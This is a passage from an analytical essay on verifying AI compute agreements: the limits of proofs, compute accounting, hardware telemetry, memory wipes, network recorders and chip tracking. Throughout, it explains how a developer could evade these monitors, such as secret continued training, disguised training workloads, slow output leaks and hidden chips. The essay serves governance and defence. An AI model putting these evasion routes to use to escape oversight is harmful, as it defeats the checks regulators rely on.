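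Even proofs of inference aren't routine yet. *Beyond Training* (2026) found in September that none of the four vendors it examined offered them as a product, and FlashProve, released two months later, is a prototype. Whether a refusal to provide a proof suggests wrongdoing therefore depends on what the proof would require. A developer's refusal to prove a frontier training run in 2026 isn't evidence of wrongdoing, because the proof would take decades. Proving a small sample of replies takes far less computation, so a provider whose model the prover supports would have a harder time explaining a refusal.

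## Why off-the-books computation stays invisible

A regulator that accepts a certificate for an agreed training run usually also wants to know whether the developer trained anything else. A short argument shows that no certificate from any proof system can settle this, however strong the cryptography. Evidence of *off-the-books computation*, meaning work that its owner never declares, has to come from the hardware.

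### Two worlds with the same messages

A developer could be in one of two worlds. In the honest world, it runs only the agreed process. In the cheating world, it runs that process in exactly the same way, along with a secret job on other machines. The verifier doesn't know which world it is in and sees only the messages it exchanges with the developer.

1. In both worlds the developer has a complete record of the agreed run, so it can compute the same commitments, the same proofs and the same answers to challenges.
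2. The cheating developer writes each message exactly as the honest one would. Nothing from the secret job goes into any message.
3. The verifier draws its challenges in the same way in both worlds, so any given transcript is equally likely in each.
4. The verifier decides on the basis of the transcript and its own random draws. It therefore accepts with the same probability p in both worlds.

Completeness requires the verifier to accept the honest developer, say with p at least 1 − ε. To miss the cheating developer with probability at most δ, it needs p to be at most δ. Both conditions can hold only if

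ε + δ ≥ 1.

A verifier that accepts 99% of honest developers also accepts 99% of cheating ones. A verifier that ignored the messages and flipped a coin would do no worse, with ε and δ both equal to one half.

The argument holds for any number of rounds, any hardness assumption and any level of skill on the developer's part, because cheating doesn't require breaking the proof system. The developer only needs enough spare hardware to run the secret job without delaying its answers. Even if it handed over the weights, the data and every intermediate value of the agreed run, the verifier could repeat the whole run and still find no trace of the secret job in those files.

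### Why a stronger proof or a promise does not help

The proof establishes that the agreed run took place and ended at the committed weights. This is true whether or not the developer also ran other computation off the books, so soundness, which protects the verifier against false statements, doesn't help expose it. Cutting the chance of a forgery from 2⁻⁴⁰ to 2⁻¹²⁸ makes it harder to certify a run that never happened, but the cheating developer doesn't need to do that.

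Adding the missing condition to the relation R would not reveal off-the-books computation. Suppose the witness must include a list of all the developer's jobs, and R checks that the agreed run is the only entry. A cheating developer can submit the same one-entry list as an honest developer. The circuit can check each entry, but it gets no input from machines that the list leaves out.

Some negative claims are provable. If a developer commits to a list of document hashes and proves that the list is sorted, it can show that a particular file is absent by opening the two adjacent entries between which the file's hash would fall. This works because the commitment fixes the whole list. No such commitment exists for all the computation done on the world's processors, so this method can't show that a developer ran nothing off the books.

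A developer's signed promise to run no other computation makes any secret job a breach that employees can report and a court can punish. But a cheating developer can sign it as easily as an honest one, so the signature by itself doesn't improve the verifier's odds of detecting a secret job.

### A certified run that continues in secret

Suppose an agreement limits training runs to 10²⁵ operations. A developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴, proves the whole run, and afterward proves any reply the auditor asks about. The developer also copies the final checkpoint to another cluster and trains the copy for a further 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Every certificate is still valid. The commitment fixes the values of the weights, but not how many copies exist or what the owner does with them. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 200 billion weights takes 400 gigabytes, which fits on one disk.

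The secret model took 2.9 × 10²⁵ operations to train, but the developer had to hide only 2 × 10²⁵ of them. A regulator who wants to know how large a secret model could be should therefore add the largest declared run to any undeclared computation it can't rule out.

A much smaller amount of further training could also matter. *Beyond Training* finds that fine-tuning removes the safeguards built into a model, although controls outside the model can survive it. Fine-tuning takes far less computation than training from scratch, so a regulator who worries about it needs a much tighter bound on off-the-books computation than one who worries only about large runs.

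### Counting what is left over

The two worlds differ physically, because the secret job needs processors, electricity, memory and usually a network connection. A verifier who can measure any of these no longer depends on messages alone, so step 4 of the argument fails.

*Compute accounting* makes use of this. The verifier finds out how many accelerators (GPUs and similar chips) a developer has, works out the most they could have done over some period, and subtracts the declared work that it has verified. For N accelerators that can each sustain r operations per second for a time t, with D verified operations, the undeclared work is at most

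U = N · r · t − D.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the same idea in chip-hours. A data center keeps a registry of its jobs, a verifier checks the registry, and the data center then argues that too few chip-hours remain for a violation.

The bound can be loose even when the verifier has checked most of the work. For example, 100,000 accelerators might each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, about 40% of the peak speed of an H100 GPU.

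- Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second.
- Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, that comes to 3.1 × 10²⁶.
- If 5% of this is unaccounted for, about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations remain.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A regulator who has verified 95% of the work on this fleet can't rule out a secret run above that threshold, because the run could fit in the remaining 5%. To rule it out, the regulator would have to account for about 97% of the work over 90 days, or more than 99% over a year, since the threshold stays fixed while the fleet's total computation grows over time.

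The rate r is also uncertain. Chips never reach their peak speed on real work, and Baker and colleagues list estimating the best speed a given job could reach on a given cluster as an open research problem. On this fleet, one percentage point of peak speed equals 7.7 × 10²⁴ operations over 90 days. If the developer convinces the auditor that its cluster manages 38% of peak when it manages 40%, about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations could go unaccounted for, even though the registry lists every chip.

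### Double-counting and repeated work

The subtraction fails if the developer can inflate D. A job listed twice in the registry is counted as using twice its chip-hours, which leaves some chips free for undeclared work. Using a different seed for each training run prevents this, just as it prevents duplicate certificates. Double counting is harder to prevent in inference, because a developer can list a stored answer to a repeated question as if the model had computed it again.

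Honest developers also repeat work when memory is short. They discard most of the forward activations and compute them again for the backward pass. An ordinary step takes about as much work as three forward passes, and full recomputation adds a fourth. If a developer declares the recomputation but stored the activations instead, a quarter of its declared work never took place. For the fleet above, that is up to 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations. A valid proof of the step doesn't reveal this, because the new weights are the same either way.

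If the auditor gave credit only for the operations that the result requires, a developer that actually recomputed its activations would seem to have a quarter of its capacity missing. Crashed jobs and idle machines cause the same problem, because lost hours look like hidden ones in the accounting. The auditor has to find out from the hardware how busy the chips were.

Repeating the declared work can help a verifier check for undeclared computation. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* notes that a replay that matches the original bit for bit also confirms the batch size, the software routines and how the developer divided the model among its chips. The verifier can use these details to simulate how heavily the job should have loaded the hardware, then compare the result with what the cluster produced. Researchers are still developing this method.

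### What each measurement can bound

| Measurement | What it can bound | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Power meters | Total work at a known site | A reliable model of how much power each job draws |
| Readings from the GPUs | Which chips are training | Readings that the owner can't alter |
| Proof-of-work puzzles | Processing capacity left free during the test | No cheaper machine that can solve the puzzles |
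| Memory challenges | Space for hidden data | A complete list of the installed memory, and a timer close to it |
| Network recorder | Results that leave the site | No way out except the recorded wires |
| Bandwidth limits | How many chips can train together | Training that still needs frequent exchanges between chips |
| Sealed monitors on the chips | Operations on each chip | A seal and a processor that both sides can trust |

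Baker and colleagues propose putting power meters in data centers and re-running a sample of the declared jobs on secured chips. The verifier then checks that the declared jobs add up to the total it expects from the meter readings. Owners could fit such meters to existing buildings.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, trained a classifier to detect training from nine readings that Nvidia GPUs provide, including power draw, temperature and memory use, sampled once per second. Across nine GPU models, it was 98.2% accurate. The method needs no access to the weights or data and doesn't slow the GPU. The classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of other jobs, so 10,000 honest inference jobs would produce about 300 false alarms. Deliberately disguised training is harder to detect, and accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest cases.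 If the developer owns the machines, special hardware must also protect the readings from tampering. Even with accurate readings, the method would detect only training, so it would miss someone using a forbidden model to answer questions.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) considers verifiers who may not trust the GPU or its host computer. One of its four measurements is modeled on proof of work, the puzzles that secure Bitcoin. Each puzzle takes a known amount of computation to solve, so a chip that is busy with something else will answer late.

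The developer could have another machine solve the puzzle, but that machine would then be busy too. This helps the developer only if the other machine is idle or solves puzzles more efficiently than a GPU. A puzzle made of the same matrix arithmetic as training would reduce that efficiency advantage. Puzzles can also fill capacity that the accounts leave unexplained, not just test for it, but this wastes electricity. Filling the unexplained 5% of the fleet above would keep 5,000 accelerators busy with useless work.

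A secret training run has to keep its weights somewhere, so a verifier can use a memory challenge to check for hidden data. The verifier fills a machine's memory with random data that the developer can't compress, then asks for the values at random positions and times the replies. According to *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, reading from a server's own main memory takes roughly 100 nanoseconds, while fetching data from another server takes 1 to 2 microseconds and reading from a fast disk takes at least 3. If the replies meet a short enough deadline, the random data must be in the machine's memory, which leaves no space for anything else. Nobody has yet shown that a timer on the network can distinguish one server's memory from another's.

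Filling the memory also interrupts normal work. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* estimates that it would take about 24 hours on a GB200, a recent Nvidia server system, mainly because the disks are slow to write. Without the disks, it estimates 43 minutes for one GB200 compute tray, or 3% of the tray's time if done once a day. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes wipes every few minutes, which would erase each new checkpoint before the developer could finish copying it to another machine. Wipes can't be that frequent if each one takes 43 minutes. The proposal includes a guess that developers would need at least a year to find training methods that work around such measures, unless AI speeds up the research. That exception could apply here, since the developers under inspection would be the ones with the strongest AI.

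*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing a network recorder on every connection between a data center and the outside world.

1. The device hashes everything that enters or leaves. The auditor receives only the hashes, and the developer keeps the traffic.
2. Glass splitters in the optical fiber give the developer a copy of what the auditor receives, so it can confirm that the device sends nothing but correct hashes.
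3. The device rewrites details that could carry hidden messages, such as port numbers and the exact timing of packets.
4. Later the auditor picks hashes at random. The developer brings the matching traffic to a secure facility, which repeats the declared jobs to see whether they explain it.

If one record in a thousand is false, an auditor has a 96% chance of finding a false record with 3,200 random checks. But Cankaya and colleagues say their device makes it hard to get the results of secret work out, and doesn't directly prevent the work.

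How much that helps depends on the size of the results. A small leak will probably remain, and *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, by the same lead author, describes keeping it below kilobits per second as far more achievable than stopping it entirely. At one kilobit per second, smuggling out a 400-gigabyte model would take about a century. At two bytes per token, though, the same leak could carry about five million tokens of text a day. Recorders are therefore much better at keeping a secretly trained model inside the building than at stopping its owner from running it there and sending out its answers.

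**Bandwidth limits.** Training a large model on many chips requires copies of the model to exchange gradients constantly, while copies that answer customers exchange little data. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates that training a model with 671 billion weights needs about 10¹¹ bytes per second in and out of each server, compared with about 10⁶ for answering customers. In the paper's tests, a cap of one megabyte per second between servers would have kept training from finishing in a reasonable time but still allowed the servers to generate text, images and video. Loading a model onto the GPUs exceeded the cap, so a real system would need an exception for it. The tests used only two servers with four GPUs in total.

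Such a cap simplifies the accounting. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside the group and very slow ones outside. At the speed assumed above, one group would need more than six years to perform 10²⁵ operations, and the auditor could know this without verifying the declared work. But the bound no longer holds if many groups can train one model together over slow connections, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin name progress in such methods as the main threat.

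**Sealed monitors.** *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a secure processor that sits beside the accelerator in a sealed enclosure and checks what the accelerator does. One of its examples is a direct count of the operations that a whole group of accelerators performs, which would replace the subtraction. Scher and Thiergart describe an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it, and think one version could be ready in less than two years and then fitted to existing chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* still lists both the enclosure and a trustworthy processor as future projects.

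A developer that wants to stay undetected has to defeat all of these measurements every time, while the verifier needs to catch it only once. But the verifier can't tell from a mismatch alone whether the cause was cheating or a hardware fault. If it treats every fault as cheating, the agreement will soon collapse, and if it excuses every fault, a cheating developer can blame faults too. The parties therefore have to agree beforehand on how to investigate mismatches.

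*Beyond Training* rated twenty ways of monitoring and controlling the use of AI models. Fifteen rely on technology already on the market, but it judged none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself. Baker and colleagues think each of their six layers of verification could be enough on its own once complete. The two assessments are compatible because *Beyond Training* rates what exists now, and Baker and colleagues agree that states could probably get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress.

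### Data centers that nobody has declared

Baker and colleagues distinguish undeclared use of known data centers from hidden data centers and large scattered collections of chips. Compute accounting addresses only the first, because N in the formula counts the chips the verifier knows about. If the secret job runs at an unknown site, every meter and recorder at the known sites gives the same readings in both worlds. Adding those readings to the transcript therefore doesn't change the two-worlds argument, and the verifier still accepts both developers equally often. Cankaya and colleagues leave this problem outside the scope of their recorder.

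A hidden site wouldn't have to be very large. At the speed assumed above, 5,000 accelerators would reach 10²⁵ operations in 58 days.

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips through the supply chain instead of searching for secret buildings, because the supply chain is narrow enough to monitor and covert data centers may be hard to detect. Better methods of distributed training will also let many small sites train a model together. Inspectors would count the chips in each data center and install cameras so that none could leave unnoticed. Alternatively, a chip could show roughly where it is by answering signals from servers around the world, since the delay in each reply limits how far the chip can be from that server. But anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its location.

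Tracking chips depends on a complete first count. If five million accelerators exist when tracking begins and the register misses one in a thousand, the 5,000 missing chips are enough for the 58-day run. Centralizing the chips would help, because fewer governments would need to take part. For sites that no register covers, the remaining evidence comes from people and intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs and interviews the most readily available of their layers, since neither requires new technology. How well these methods work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are.

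### What to verify, and how

In late 2026 researchers disagreed about whether to focus mostly on verifying inference. *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) defines *inference-only verification* as showing that monitored chips run only permitted models. This could support a worldwide pause on training. *Training verification* checks that training stays within agreed limits. Lui considers it harder, but it would let some training continue. According to Lui, the AI 2040 plan recommends starting with inference and adding training later. Lui warns against staking all or most of the technical and political effort on inference-only verification, without calling it useless.

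For known data centers, the technical case for the inference-first plan is strong. If all training is forbidden, the verifier doesn't have to work out which run was allowed or how many operations it took. Bandwidth limits and memory wipes can obstruct every large run at once, and proofs of inference are already far more practical than proofs of training. But hidden chips remain a problem under either plan, and Lui's definition includes measures to account for undeclared computation. The plan's drawback is political, because governments that can verify only inference have to choose between stopping all large training runs and accepting some they can't check, and many might prefer not to sign.

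In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that companies regularly report how much of their computation goes to AI research, safety research and customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. Lifland argues that nearly every restriction meant to slow AI research, short of switching the GPUs off, depends on such reports. This includes even a rule about when a company may start using a new model internally, Lifland argues, because the company could break the rule on computers that nobody monitors effectively.

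In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe the records this would require, a database that lists every job with its GPU-hours. In their example, research to make models more capable falls from 66% of a company's computation to 20%. They argue that their basic method wouldn't withstand determined cheating, but that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. That error is tolerable for a rule requiring a cut from 66% to 20%, but much too large for a ban on single runs above 10²⁵ operations, because 6% of the fleet described above could perform about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days.

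Researchers also disagree about how to check the declared work. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes re-execution as the main method. Three computers, one trusted by the developer, one by the verifier and one by a third party, would sit in an isolated room in the developer's data center and repeat randomly chosen jobs. A verdict would leave the room only if all three agreed. The verifier's own machine would handle the developer's weights and its customers' data, so a leak of even a few bits could matter. Zero-knowledge proofs are the backup plan if the technology matures, because they would keep the verifier's devices away from the data altogether. Peigné and colleagues, whose blueprint proves sampled training steps, are more confident that proofs can check the work.

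The main obstacle to proving sampled inference is proving the exact rounding that the GPUs did, which remains an open problem. Proving time matters less. At zkLLM's speed on its largest model, 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens, proving 3,200 samples would take about 30 GPU-days, and the fleet above has nine million GPU-days in 90 days. Even if a model took a hundred times as long to prove, the proofs would use only 0.03% of that capacity. Until someone solves the rounding problem, exact re-execution has an advantage for compute accounting, because it also shows how heavily the declared job loaded the chips.

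None of these tools is ready for use in a treaty. In *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), David (in Somerville), who writes as a non-expert, expects that a pause on training today would probably mean shutting data centers down and relying on inspectors and satellites. A shutdown is the easiest case for accounting for computation at a known site, because if the building draws almost no power, a meter can rule out a large secret run there without any certificate.
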